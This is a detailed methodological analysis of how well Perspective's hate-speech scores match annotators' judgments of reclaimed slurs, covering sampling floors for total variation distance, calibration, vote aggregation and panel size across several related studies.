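The f-word lists are consistent with the cancellation in the averages. On these posts, Perspective was too harsh towards insiders and too lenient towards outsiders. If the author is assumed to be an insider, all three differences are negative. One post (−0.72) is a string of playful variations on "gay" and the slur, and another (−0.62) mocks people who use slurs to seem daring. If the author is assumed to be an outsider, all three differences are positive. The largest, +0.93, is for a sexual remark about muscular gay men. With six annotators, a difference that large is possible only if all six would report the post and Perspective scored it about 0.07.

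The remaining f-word post on the in-group list (−0.70) says that smoking twenty at once is insanity, using the word in its British sense of cigarettes. Perspective's error is unrelated to the author's identity, but it still adds to the in-group ATV. It would also add to the out-group ATV if the annotators were equally willing to judge the post harmless when an outsider wrote it. Such errors make Perspective look worse overall but don't show whether its scores are closer to the annotators' judgments of posts by in-group or out-group authors.

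For the n-word, the differences for the three in-group posts all lie between −0.72 and −0.74. The posts are everyday remarks, such as one about getting drunk with friends and one expressing surprise that somebody "doubled down". None contains an insult, so they are the clearest cases of Perspective reacting to the word itself. The out-group list includes a post whose writer hates being called the word (−0.50). The out-group label assumes that the writer is not Black, but a person with that complaint probably is. Annotators had the reverse problem, and told the researchers that in many posts they could not imagine the slur as reclaimed.

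The researchers identify three recurring causes: repeated or combined slurs, other meanings of the word, and missing context. Their example of missing context is a post paraphrasing lyrics from "Self", a song by the rapper Noname, which Perspective scored 0.62 above the annotators' in-group share. These explanations fit the posts, but they come from the 18 most extreme differences among 600. Perspective's score for a typical post may differ from the annotators' share for other reasons, including that its scores are too high overall.

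### Interviews with seven annotators

Chance and colleagues also interviewed seven of the annotators, two each for the n-word and b-word and three for the f-word. Both people interviewed about the n-word had come to believe that only insiders may use it. If the other four annotators thought the same, that would explain the jump from 0.24 to 0.54, but not why the share didn't go higher. One of these two interviewees distinguished the spelling that ends in "-a", which Black speakers commonly reclaim, from the one that ends in "-er", which more strongly signals malice. A text-only classifier receives the spelling, so Perspective had access to some of the information these annotators cared about.

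One trans interviewee who had annotated the f-word did not reclaim it and saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. The study counted every LGBTQIA+ annotator as in-group, but for this person the word was out-group language. Averaging over six annotators hides the difference between people judging a word they consider their own and people judging a neighbouring group's word, and each annotator has a sixth of the weight in every share.

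The b-word interviews were more about missing context. One annotator suspected that some posts were about women of colour but found them written so flatly that each "could be nothing or hate speech". Another described a post saying that women want a "lemonade moment". One annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade*, another thought it was nonsense, and the two gave it opposite labels for context. Some of the spread in the shares thus comes from people reading the same words differently, and would remain even if they all agreed on who may use the slur.

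### Replacing shares with votes

In the appendix, Chance and colleagues give each post a single label instead of using the share of annotators who called it hate speech. They try majority vote and an "at-least-one" rule, which counts a post as hate speech if any annotator called it that.

| Slur | At least one: in-group | At least one: out-group | Majority: in-group | Majority: out-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
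| f-word | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| n-word | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

For the n-word, the out-group distance is lower under either rule, as it is with shares. For the f-word, majority vote turns a near-tie into a gap of 0.39. For the b-word, majority vote reverses the order and the at-least-one rule produces a tie, so the one exception to the paper's general conclusion depends on how we combine the annotators' labels.

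The distances are expected to change somewhat with the way the annotators' answers are combined. Suppose Perspective scores a post 0.70, and two of six annotators would report it if an insider wrote it, while four would if an outsider did. Using the share of annotators who would report the post, the distances are 0.37 for the insider and 0.03 for the outsider. With majority votes, the human labels become 0 and 1, and the distances are 0.70 and 0.30. With the at-least-one rule, both labels are 1 and both distances are 0.30, so this rule can completely hide the effect of the supposed author.

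However, two of the majority figures are too large to be averages of this kind. The distance between a majority label and the share of yes answers is never greater than the share. If the label is 0, the distance equals the share, and if the label is 1, the share is at least a half and the distance is at most a half. By the triangle inequality, the average distance between the majority label and the score is therefore at most the average share plus the ATV. For the n-word with an in-group author, this limit is 0.24 + 0.42 = 0.66, but the table has 0.74. For the f-word, the limit is 0.60, but the table has 0.69.

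The appendix table lists the out-group column first, unlike the main table, so someone might have swapped the headings. But 0.74 would still be too high if it belonged to the out-group supposition. The limit would then be 0.60, because the distance between a majority label and a share is also never more than the share who said no.

The researchers do not explain how they calculated these figures. They may have used a cut-off to turn Perspective's scores into yes-or-no labels, in which case the figures would not be comparable with the ATVs. Pooling the 100 posts would not alone explain the two large figures, because a pooled distance is never larger than the average distance. The appendix table therefore adds little to the evidence about the f-word or the b-word. The order of the distances for the n-word still holds, but we can't tell what a distance of 0.74 means.

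### Whether the scores are probabilities

Hartmann and colleagues object to treating Perspective's scores as calibrated, and an earlier experiment tested that assumption directly for a related score. For *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues collected tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They drew 50 tweets from each band of 0.05 on Perspective's toxicity scale, 1,000 in total, and had five trained annotators label each one. They then fitted a curve relating the score to the probability that a majority would call a tweet toxic.

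A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2. Curves fitted to each annotator separately were also well below the scores, so using majority votes does not explain the result. Perspective still ranked the tweets well. Its area under the ROC curve, the probability that it scores a random toxic tweet above a random non-toxic one, was 0.899. But ATV depends on the size of the scores, which were far too high.

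Inflation that large would reverse the n-word result. A post with average shares (0.24 for an insider and 0.54 for an outsider) and a score of 0.70 has distances of 0.46 and 0.16, so the out-group supposition fits better by 0.30. If the score were 0.20 instead, the distances would be 0.04 and 0.34, and the in-group supposition would fit better by 0.30.

The real correction is probably much smaller. Vidgen and colleagues tested the toxicity score from an older version of the model on 1,000 tweets, and no annotator labelled more than 103 of them as toxic. In the audit, more than half of the answers about outsiders were yes. If Jigsaw normalised its scores to an evenly balanced dataset, as Hartmann and colleagues argue, the scores should be least inflated where about half the answers are yes.

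That argument suggests a different bias. Depending on the slur, 52% to 56% of the answers about outsiders were yes, compared with 24% to 38% of the answers about insiders. Scores built for a half-and-half mixture would therefore tend to fit the answers about outsiders better, even if the model had learned nothing about who uses slurs. But this tendency should then appear for all three slurs, and it doesn't appear for the f-word or the b-word. The high scores for n-word posts need some further explanation, and the most obvious is that the model reacts strongly to the word itself.

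A direct check would be to group the audit's posts by score and measure what share of annotators would report the posts in each group. This could show whether the scale was too high for these posts, though with 100 posts per slur the groups would be small.

### Identity attacks and reports of hate speech

A gap can also arise because Perspective scores identity attacks, while the annotators said what they would want a model to report. Chance and colleagues recognise that people who agree on a post's intent may still have different thresholds for automatic flagging.

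The audit's data suggest that this matters. Annotators were also asked whether the use of the slur was derogatory, without assuming anything about the author. For the b-word, 63% of possible answers were yes, while 52% favoured reporting the post even if its author was an outsider. Annotators evidently considered some uses derogatory but did not want a machine to act on them. For the n-word, 46% called the use derogatory and 54% wanted it reported if the author was an outsider, so some annotators would report an outsider for a use they didn't consider derogatory in itself.

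"Derogatory" doesn't mean the same as "identity attack" either, and the instructions said the term could include mock rudeness. Still, changing the question moved the b-word average by 0.11, close to the 0.15 from changing the author. The mismatch between Perspective's question and the annotators' could be large enough to produce the b-word gap of 0.04 in either direction.

In one of the b-word posts on which Perspective was most lenient, the writer tells somebody that they have never played sports. Another accuses a woman of seeking fame through her campaigning about endometriosis. Both use the slur against an individual, so a reader could reasonably call them insults rather than attacks on women as a group. Perspective scores insults separately, so a low identity attack score need not mean that it missed the hostility. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*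 found that people who all agreed that a comment was toxic still disagreed about its type, such as whether it was a threat or an insult. A distance computed from one narrow attribute includes some of that disagreement about type.

The mismatch alone cannot explain the difference between the two n-word distances, because Perspective's question was the same in both comparisons. But it does affect where the scores lie, and therefore how much of the shift in the annotators' ratings the distances reflect.

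### Blank answers and posts with several slurs

Annotators could leave a question blank if they couldn't answer it. They left the two reporting questions blank seven times or fewer per question for the f-word and n-word, but 64 and 63 times out of 900 for the b-word. In some b-word posts, the word referred to a real dog. One annotator skipped posts that also contained slurs against groups they did not belong to.

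Chance and colleagues divided the number of yes answers by nine, the total number of b-word annotators, which treats a blank as a no. If four people skip a post and two of the other five would report it, its share is 0.22 by this method and 0.40 if we leave out the blanks. Across the b-word set, leaving out the blanks raises the average share from 0.38 to 0.41 for insiders and from 0.52 to 0.56 for outsiders.

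Changes of this size are comparable to the gap between the two b-word ATVs, but they probably would not reverse it. For a reversal, the higher shares would have to be further from the scores for the in-group and closer to them for the out-group. This is unlikely because the scores would have to be mostly below the in-group shares and mostly above the out-group shares, and the out-group shares are higher on average.

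The paper treats blanks inconsistently. It leaves them out of its alpha values and out of a comparison involving the 25 posts that contain more than one of the three slurs. Chance and colleagues write that 66.9% of annotators labelled these posts as written by an outsider, compared with 55.8% for the whole corpus, but annotators were never asked to guess who the author was. The 55.8% is exactly the proportion of yes answers, excluding blanks, to the question about reporting an outsider. Annotators were apparently more willing to report outsiders for posts with several slurs, and the paper seems to misdescribe this result.

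These posts also make the suppositions ambiguous. A Black man is in the in-group for the n-word but usually not for the b-word. An annotator told to suppose that a post containing both words has an "in-group" author must decide whether to imagine a Black woman or someone who belongs to only one of the groups.

### The researchers' own limits

Chance and colleagues say that their annotators do not represent their communities, and they think it is a mistake to seek a representative subsample for a subject this personal. They did not train the annotators or control for whether English was their first language, and they showed them the posts without profile pictures, follower networks or replies. They think the low agreement shows that recruiting members of a targeted community is not enough to produce a reliable set of correct labels. That view is in tension with using the average of six members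 as the standard for measuring Perspective's distance, although using shares at least preserves the disagreement that a majority vote would remove.

The researchers do not support predicting writers' identities to improve hate-speech detection, because it "supports surveillance infrastructure". They therefore reject one way of telling the classifier who wrote each post, which would be the obvious technical response to the n-word result. They also chose not to infer who wrote the posts they studied from location, biography or dialect, since mistakes would lead to wrong conclusions about how people were using the slurs. As alternatives, they discuss smaller models built for particular communities and systems that represent several reasonable judgments.

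Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept information about who is speaking and who is targeted, and to report when that information is missing. They acknowledge that this would mean holding more personal data about the people for whom it is riskiest. Letting writers supply the information voluntarily would reconcile these positions, but a platform would then have to decide whether to believe a stranger who claims to be an insider.

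Without information about who wrote a text, even an ideal classifier's two ATVs for a slur must add up to at least the average amount that annotators' answers change with the author. For the n-word, Perspective's two ATVs add up to 0.56 and the annotators' answers changed by at least 0.30 on average, so a better model that reads only the text could remove at most 0.26 of the total. The rest comes from the annotators' judgment that the same words deserve different treatment depending on who wrote them.

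## How many annotators the measure needs

Chance and colleagues estimated each share from six or nine people, and another six or nine would have given somewhat different shares. Total variation distance includes this sampling variation as disagreement with the classifier, so even a classifier that predicted exactly what share of a community would report each post would have an average distance above zero. That average is the sampling floor, and with six annotators it is about as large as some of the distances in the audit.

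### The sampling floor

Suppose exactly half of a community would report a post, and a perfect classifier scores it 0.50. If we ask six members chosen at random, the number who say yes varies like the number of heads in six coin tosses.

| Yes answers | Probability | Distance from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20/64 | 0 |
| 2 or 4 | 30/64 | 0.167 |
| 1 or 5 | 12/64 | 0.333 |
| 0 or 6 | 2/64 | 0.500 |

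Weighting each distance by its probability gives an average of 0.156. The classifier is right, so the whole distance comes from having only six annotators.

For a true share p and n annotators, the floor is

(2/n) · k · C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹

where k is the smallest whole number above np and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (2025) credits the exact formula for this kind of average deviation to Abraham de Moivre, who published it in 1730. The table shows some of its values.

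| Annotators per text | True share 0.5 | True share 0.3 | True share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.118 |
| 6 | 0.156 | 0.151 | 0.106 |
| 9 | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.024 |

The floor is highest for evenly divided texts, which are the texts that make label distributions worth using. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss* (2014) gives a simpler upper limit on the floor, √(p(1 − p)/n), and the floor is usually about 0.8 times that limit. Halving the floor therefore takes roughly four times as many annotators.

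Adding texts does not lower the floor. If a panel happens to be too strict on one text and too lenient on the next, both distances are positive and can't cancel. With more texts, the ATV of a perfect classifier therefore converges to the floor, not to zero. Sampling errors in the signed difference do cancel across texts, provided that each text has its own random panel.

The floor also rises with the number of labels. The same 2014 paper implies that the floor is at most half of √((S − 1)/n) for S labels and n annotators. With five annotators, this limit is 0.22 for two labels and 0.67 for ten, so two studies with equally good classifiers can report very different distances.

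### A reward for predicting the median

With few annotators, a wrong score can have a smaller expected distance than the true share. Suppose one person in ten would report a post. A panel of six then has a 53% chance of containing nobody who would. The correct score, 0.10, has an expected distance of 0.106 from the panel's answers. A score of 0 has a smaller expected distance, 0.100, because that is the average share of yes answers.

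An average absolute difference is smallest at the median of the possible results. If we raise the score slightly, it gets closer to every result above it and further from every result below it, so the best score has half the probability on each side. The true share is the mean of the possible results, and with n annotators the median can differ from it by up to 1/n, which is 0.17 for six annotators and 0.01 for a hundred.

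In the extreme case, each text has a single annotator. If 40% of people would say yes to a text, a classifier that correctly gives it a score of 0.40 has an expected distance of 0.48 from the annotator's label, but a score of 0 would reduce that to 0.40. A classifier would therefore minimize its expected distance by rounding every score to 0 or 1, which reproduces the majority vote that label distributions were meant to replace.

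This qualifies a claim by Baan and colleagues that their per-text distance has the advantage of being a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Total variation distance meets this condition when the human shares are the true ones. When the shares are estimates from a few votes, a more extreme answer can score better. The gain is small in the six-person example, at 0.006, but it could decide a comparison between two nearly tied classifiers.

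### Distances measured against 100 votes

Baan and colleagues introduced the per-text distance, DistCE, on ChaosNLI, a dataset with so many votes per example that neither problem matters much. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced the dataset. In natural language inference, annotators read one statement and decide whether a second is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For two of the three parts of ChaosNLI, SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues chose examples on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new votes for each. The most common label changed for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples.

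Collecting more votes doesn't help if many annotators are careless. Nie and colleagues checked quality with questions that had nearly unanimous answers. They could not rely on agreement in general, because disagreement was what they wanted to measure. About 40% of candidates failed an entry test of five near-unanimous questions, and roughly one in ten of the later questions was a hidden check.

Baan and colleagues first showed that judging a model's confidence against majority votes can make the model appear better calibrated than a perfect copy of human opinion. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A predictor that copies the 100-vote distribution always favors the majority label, so it is always counted as correct. Its average confidence is only about 0.75 because people disagree,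 which gives it an error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model that Baan and colleagues had trained for the task, had a lower error of 0.14. DistCE reverses the order, with 0 for the copy and 0.26 for RoBERTa.

They then applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by one fixed number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident about every text. They tuned this number on the test data so that the method would perform as well as possible. The error against majority votes fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, there were fewer very large distances, but also fewer texts on which the model matched people almost exactly. Because scaling uses the same number for every text, it can't lower the model's confidence only on the texts where people disagree.

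To judge whether 0.22 is good, Baan and colleagues built two artificial classifiers, each from 20 of the 100 votes on every text. The two classifiers' distances were spread nearly identically, while RoBERTa's reached much higher values, with or without scaling.

This human benchmark slightly understates the typical distance, because the 20 votes are among the 100 that serve as the reference. The variance of the difference between the two shares is p(1 − p)(1/20 − 1/100). If the 20 votes had come from other people, the minus sign would be a plus, and the typical distance would be about 22% larger. For an evenly divided text with two labels, it would be 0.10 instead of 0.08, and RoBERTa would still do much worse than the human annotators.

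Nie and colleagues had avoided the overlap by recruiting a separate panel of 100 people for 200 examples from each part of the dataset. They measured Jensen-Shannon distance, which also runs from 0 to 1. The two human panels were 0.06 apart on the SNLI examples and 0.07 apart on the MNLI examples, while the closest models were 0.22 and 0.31 from the human labels. On the MNLI examples, no model beat a baseline that gave all three labels the same probability. Without that baseline, readers could have mistaken 0.31 for a modest success.

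### Ten votes for training, more for testing

Few projects can pay for 100 votes per text. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested how many votes per text a model needs for training. Kohli trained models on ChaosNLI label distributions built from random subsets of the votes, then compared their predictions on other texts with the distributions from all 100 votes. A baseline model was trained on majority labels. Training on all 100 votes improved on this baseline, and the table shows how much of that improvement each subset size achieved.

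| Votes per training text | Match to the human distribution | Ranking of texts by how much they divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The first column uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is related to total variation distance. Kohli's explanation is that this divergence depends mainly on the most popular label's share, which can be estimated well from a few votes, while the ranking also depends on the rarer labels. He found the same order in a smaller test on chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe.

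Kohli reduced the votes only in the training data, so the result does not show that ten annotators are enough for an audit. A model trained on about 2,200 texts can average out random errors in the labels, because some shares are too high and others too low. These errors do not cancel out in an audit based on absolute distances, so with ten annotators even a perfect classifier would show a distance of 0.12 on evenly divided texts.

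A smaller reference panel may raise the measured divergence. In one check, Kohli trained models on 80 of the votes and tested them against the other 20. The average divergence was 0.17, compared with 0.14 when he trained and tested with all 100. The smaller training panel may explain some of the increase, but noise in the 20 test votes is the likelier cause, because he had found that going from 50 to 100 training votes made little difference.

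*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) studied how reliably researchers can measure polarization between groups of annotators. Its estimates improved only marginally beyond 20 annotators per text, and some variability remained no matter how many there were. Twenty is also a reasonable target for total variation distance, but the floor does not disappear at that number.

### Distances between people

Researchers can also compare the classifier's distance with the distance between two groups of people. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* for passages that annotators had sorted into ten categories of solidarity or hostility towards migrants. They treated the votes of three language models as a distribution and compared it with the votes of at least three annotators.

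| Comparison with the annotators | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Other annotators, over ten random splits | 0.45 |
| Three language models together | 0.49 |
| One language model | 0.57 to 0.59 |
| Model answers shuffled between passages | 0.75 |

The other rows show that the three models together closed 87% of the gap between the distance for shuffled answers and the distance between people, so 0.49 is not as poor as it looks on its own. Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement.

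However, 0.45 is an easier target than it appears. Four or five student assistants labelled these passages, so a random split leaves only two or three people on a side, and both sides contribute sampling error. A model's answers are instead compared with the full panel. In the simpler case of six annotators and an evenly divided yes-or-no question, two halves of three would differ by 0.31 on average, while a perfect predictor would differ from the full panel by only 0.16. A classifier could therefore beat a split-half baseline and still be far from perfect, which makes the three models' failure to reach 0.45 more serious than a gap of 0.04 suggests.

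The single models were also at a disadvantage because each put all its probability on one category. The distance then equals the share of annotators who chose a different category, so a distance of 0.58 means that on average 42% of annotators chose the model's category. Three models voting together can split their probability across categories, which would reduce their distance on passages where annotators disagree, even if each model were no more accurate.

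The same caution applies when researchers compare people with themselves, as the slur audit did. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had the same five people judge 225 statements twice, once against a written description and once against the photograph it described. The average distance between the two sets of answers was 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.53). If five people answered a yes-or-no question at random on two occasions, with yes and no equally likely, the shares answering yes would differ by 0.25 on average. The baseline for this study is probably lower, because people tend to repeat their answers and were unanimous about many statements. Asking them about the same description twice would measure it. The confidence interval shows how precisely the study estimated 0.48, but that figure still includes whatever distance comes from using a small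 panel. Riedler and colleagues acknowledge that more annotators per statement would give steadier estimates.

### More texts or more raters

A fixed budget buys either more texts or more raters for each text. Findings differ on which is better, mainly because studies use different measures.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models with human judgments. Extra raters helped more than extra texts when the metric was mean absolute error, and telling the models apart took at least 25 raters per text, even with 1,000 texts. Extra texts helped more when the metric was the number of texts on which each model was closer to the human judgments.

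*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the opposite of the first result for a different task, ranking systems by their human ratings. One rating on each of many documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many. Errors can cancel out when ratings are averaged across documents, and adding documents also makes an unusual selection less likely, so a second rating of the same document helps less than a rating of a new one. Having more raters per text has an additional benefit when measuring an absolute distance, because the distance's sampling floor depends only on the number of raters per text.

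These studies don't account for the same people rating every post, as six people did in the slur audit. A rater who dislikes profanity affects all 100 shares, so 600 answers from six people contain less information about a community than 600 answers from 600 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using a safety dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. They simulated one predictor that matched the raters and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered, and tested whether the difference in mean absolute error was statistically significant.

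With 1,000 ratings, drawing new raters separately for each conversation gave a p-value of 0.020, while keeping each rater's answers together across conversations gave 0.032. The first method makes results look more certain than they are. The best division of the 1,000 ratings also changed, from 40 raters on 25 conversations with the first method to 100 raters on ten conversations with the second.

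Ten texts would be too few to audit a real classifier well. Pandita and colleagues altered answers at random, so the errors were spread evenly over the conversations. But Perspective's largest errors are concentrated in certain kinds of post, such as song lyrics and British slang, and a sample of ten posts could easily include none of these.

The audit had enough ratings but too few people. For the n-word, Chance and colleagues collected 600 answers to each question. Twenty people each rating the same 30 posts would have given the same number of answers and lowered the floor on evenly divided posts from 0.156 to 0.088, though the uncertainty from the choice of posts would have been about 1.8 times as large.

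### The reclaimed-slur distances against the floor

Chance and colleagues don't report a sampling floor or a baseline, so we estimate both below from their label counts and Krippendorff's alphas.

Let m be the average share of yes answers over all posts. If alpha is 0, annotators disagree as much as they would if every post had the true share m. The higher alpha is, the more the true shares differ between posts and the less annotators disagree about each one. The average of p(1 − p) is about (1 − alpha) · m(1 − m). Dividing this by the number of annotators, taking the square root and multiplying by 0.8 gives an approximate floor.

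The same figures set an upper limit on the ATV of a program that gives every post the score m. The limit is the standard deviation of the shares across posts, which is the square root of m(1 − m) · (1 − (1 − alpha)(n − 1)/n).

| Slur and supposed author | Perspective's ATV | Approximate floor | Highest possible ATV for a constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-word, in-group | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
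| n-word, out-group | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| f-word, in-group | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| f-word, out-group | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| b-word, in-group | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| b-word, out-group | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The n-word's out-group distance, the best result in the audit, is no larger than the floor, but Perspective may not have predicted the answers perfectly. The floor assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the community, and the alpha of −0.06 indicates that the six annotators' shares varied less from post to post than they would with independent draws. Blanket rules about outsiders could cause this.

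With so little variation, a program could reproduce most of the n-word pattern by giving every post the same score. If that score were 0.54, the program's out-group ATV would be at most 0.17. It would be about 0.14, the same as Perspective's, if the shares have a roughly bell-shaped spread. The program's in-group ATV would be at least 0.30, since the average in-group share is 0.24.

For the f-word, Perspective does no better than a constant under either assumption. A fixed score of 0.29 would certainly have been closer to the in-group answers than Perspective's scores were, and one of 0.56 would have been at least about as close to the out-group answers. Chance and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores correlated least with the annotators' shares for this slur. The b-word is the only word for which both distances are clearly below the constant's upper limit. But a bell-shaped spread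 would give the constant distances of about 0.21 and 0.23, so Perspective's advantage is probably small.

We chose the constants knowing the average answer, which gives them an unfair advantage over Perspective. Rescaling Perspective's scores to the right average might reduce its distances too. But one average for 100 posts is very little information, and a useful classifier should be able to beat a constant based on it.

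### Whether the n-word gap survives

The out-group distance of 0.14 is weak evidence of how well Perspective judges individual posts. The gap of 0.28 between the two n-word distances is better supported, because small panels tend to shrink such a gap.

Suppose the true shares on every post are 0.24 for an insider and 0.54 for an outsider, and Perspective always gives 0.66. The true distances are 0.42 and 0.12, a gap of 0.30. With six random annotators, the observed in-group share is almost always below the score, so errors in both directions cancel and the average distance stays at 0.42. The observed out-group share is often above the score, so errors don't fully cancel and the average distance rises to 0.18, which reduces the expected gap to 0.24.

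The choice of posts can't explain the gap either. On any post, the gap is at most the change in the annotators' share, and that change can't exceed 1. The average squared gap is therefore no larger than the average change, which is about 0.30 if annotators were rarely stricter with insiders. The standard error over 100 posts is then at most about 0.05, so a 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs, at its widest, from 0.19 to 0.37.

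The same calculation gives a margin of at most 0.10 for the f-word and 0.08 for the b-word, so their gaps of 0.01 and −0.04 are within the margins. Because those margins are upper limits, the b-word gap might be distinguishable from zero if the margin were calculated from the individual posts, but the published averages don't show that it is.

The choice of annotators is harder to dismiss. Because the same six people answered both questions, a generally strict annotator raises both shares, and most of that strictness cancels when we subtract the distances. But differences in how much each person's answers depend on the author don't cancel. The average rise of 0.30 could come from six people who each became somewhat stricter, or from a few who changed completely.

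If the six annotators' rises were spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.40, the 95% confidence interval for the community's average rise would be about 0.22 to 0.38. If three annotators had a rise of 0.60 and the other three had none, the interval would be about −0.04 to 0.64. The paper doesn't give each annotator's rise. The near-zero agreement about outsiders makes a pattern like the second plausible, although the interviews show that at least two annotators believed only insiders may use the word.

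A simpler test checks only whether each person became stricter. If the author made no difference in the wider community, all six people would move in the same direction with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. That is the strongest result this test can give with six people, and a single exception would raise the probability to 0.22. The gap therefore holds for these annotators and probably for similar posts, which is all that Chance and colleagues claim. Its size among Black readers in general remains very uncertain.

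### Intervals, baselines and a corrected distance

A better confidence interval would resample posts and annotators together, as Pandita and colleagues do. For the n-word, we would randomly draw 100 posts from the original 100 and six annotators from the original six, allowing repeats in both draws. We would keep each chosen annotator's answers to both questions on every chosen post and recalculate the gap. The interval would be the middle 95% of the results from 1,000 repetitions.

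Six annotators are few even for resampling. A resampled panel contains only about four different people on average, which raises the distances, and the interval for an average over annotators is roughly 9% too narrow. Resampling is more reliable for the gap between the two ATVs than for either ATV alone, and it cannot show the views of people who never took part.

A human baseline needs panels of equal size. Researchers can compare both the classifier and one half of the annotators with the same other half, repeating this over many splits, rather than comparing the two halves with each other and the classifier with everyone. With six annotators and an evenly divided post, a perfect classifier would have a distance of 0.25 and the human half 0.31, because the human half has its own sampling error. A constant-score baseline needs no extra annotations, and researchers can keep it fair by choosing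 the constant on half the posts and testing it on the rest.

The floor itself is easier to remove if we square the differences instead of taking absolute values. The expected squared difference between an observed share p̂ and a score q is exactly

(p − q)² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term is sampling noise and does not depend on the score, so the true share is the best prediction however few annotators there are. We can use the same answers to estimate the noise, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), and subtract it from the squared difference. In the invented example from the start, two of six people would report a post that the classifier scores 0.80. The squared difference is 0.218 and the correction is 0.044, which leaves 0.173. The corrected distance is the square root of this, 0.42, compared with 0.47 before the correction.

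The correction works only on average. If the score had been 0.33, the corrected value for that post would have been −0.044, even though a squared distance can't be negative. Over many posts, the negative and positive errors cancel, which they can't do with absolute distances. The correction requires at least two annotators per post, as well as each post's share and score, so we can't apply it to the audit's published averages.

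The correction also accounts only for chance variation in individual answers. If the same six people rate every post and happen to be stricter than their community, all the shares will be too high, and neither the correction nor another thousand posts would reveal the error. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that the measured disagreement between a fixed set of labelers approaches its true value as the number of texts grows, but that value describes only those labelers. Learning how well they represent anyone else requires recruiting more people.

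## Other studies that vary who wrote the text or who rates it

The audit compared one classifier with six or nine people per slur. Other researchers have recruited different people, chosen different texts, or varied the raters instead of the supposed author. Most publish overall rates but not the answers for each text, so we calculated pooled distances from those rates. Each pooled distance is a lower bound on how much judgments of individual texts differ on average.

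### Gender-queer annotators and the supposed author

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, changed the supposed author, as the audit did. They started with tweets by people whose profiles list non-binary pronouns. In the tweets that Detoxify rated highly toxic, they looked for slurs that the writer seemed to use without contempt and replaced each one with a blank. This produced 109 templates, which they filled with each of eight LGBTQ slurs in turn.

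The six annotators were transgender or non-binary and came from Queer in AI, one of the networks that Chance and colleagues later used. Two of them judged each text twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that the author did not. They could label the text harmful, not harmful or uncertain.

The annotators called 15.5% of the texts harmful with an in-group author and 82.4% with an out-group author, which gives a pooled distance of 0.67. People were also stricter with outsiders in the audit, but the corresponding shifts were smaller, between 0.15 and 0.30.

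Part of the difference comes from the definition of "harmful" that Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators. Nine of its eleven criteria apply only to outsiders, such as using a slur pejoratively and negatively stereotyping a minority. The two that apply to everyone are causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system. An annotator who followed the definition exactly had to call an insider's contemptuous use of a slur harmless unless it met one of those two. The audit's annotators had no such definition and answered from their own experience.

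The choice of texts also widened the gap. Apparently friendly uses by non-binary writers give an annotator little to object to if the author is an insider. The audit included openly hateful posts, and an annotator who would report a post whoever wrote it can't become stricter when the author changes. Both annotators also thought that 464 of the texts clearly implied an insider, for example because the writer says "us". To suppose that an outsider wrote one of these, an annotator has to imagine someone who falsely claims to belong, which can look like mockery.

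Dorn and colleagues removed 88 texts that one annotator labeled harmful and the other labeled not harmful. This had a smaller effect, because putting all 88 back with a share of 0.50 under both suppositions lowers the pooled distance to about 0.59.

The two studies also differ on how often annotators agreed and on how they judged quoted slurs. The gender-queer annotators gave matching answers for 83% of texts when they supposed the author was an insider and 69.5% when they supposed an outsider. In the audit, the n-word annotators also agreed less when they supposed an outsider, but the other two groups agreed slightly more. The gender-queer annotators were relatively forgiving of outsiders who quoted a slur or recalled hearing one. The n-word annotators in the audit were especially likely to change their answer about a quoted slur when the supposed author changed.

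### Telling a model who the author is

Dorn and colleagues also tested whether language models take the author into account. They used GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, which are now outdated. The first prompt contained the definition of harm and the text. The second added a sentence saying whether an insider or an outsider had written the text, and the third also included four worked examples with explanations.

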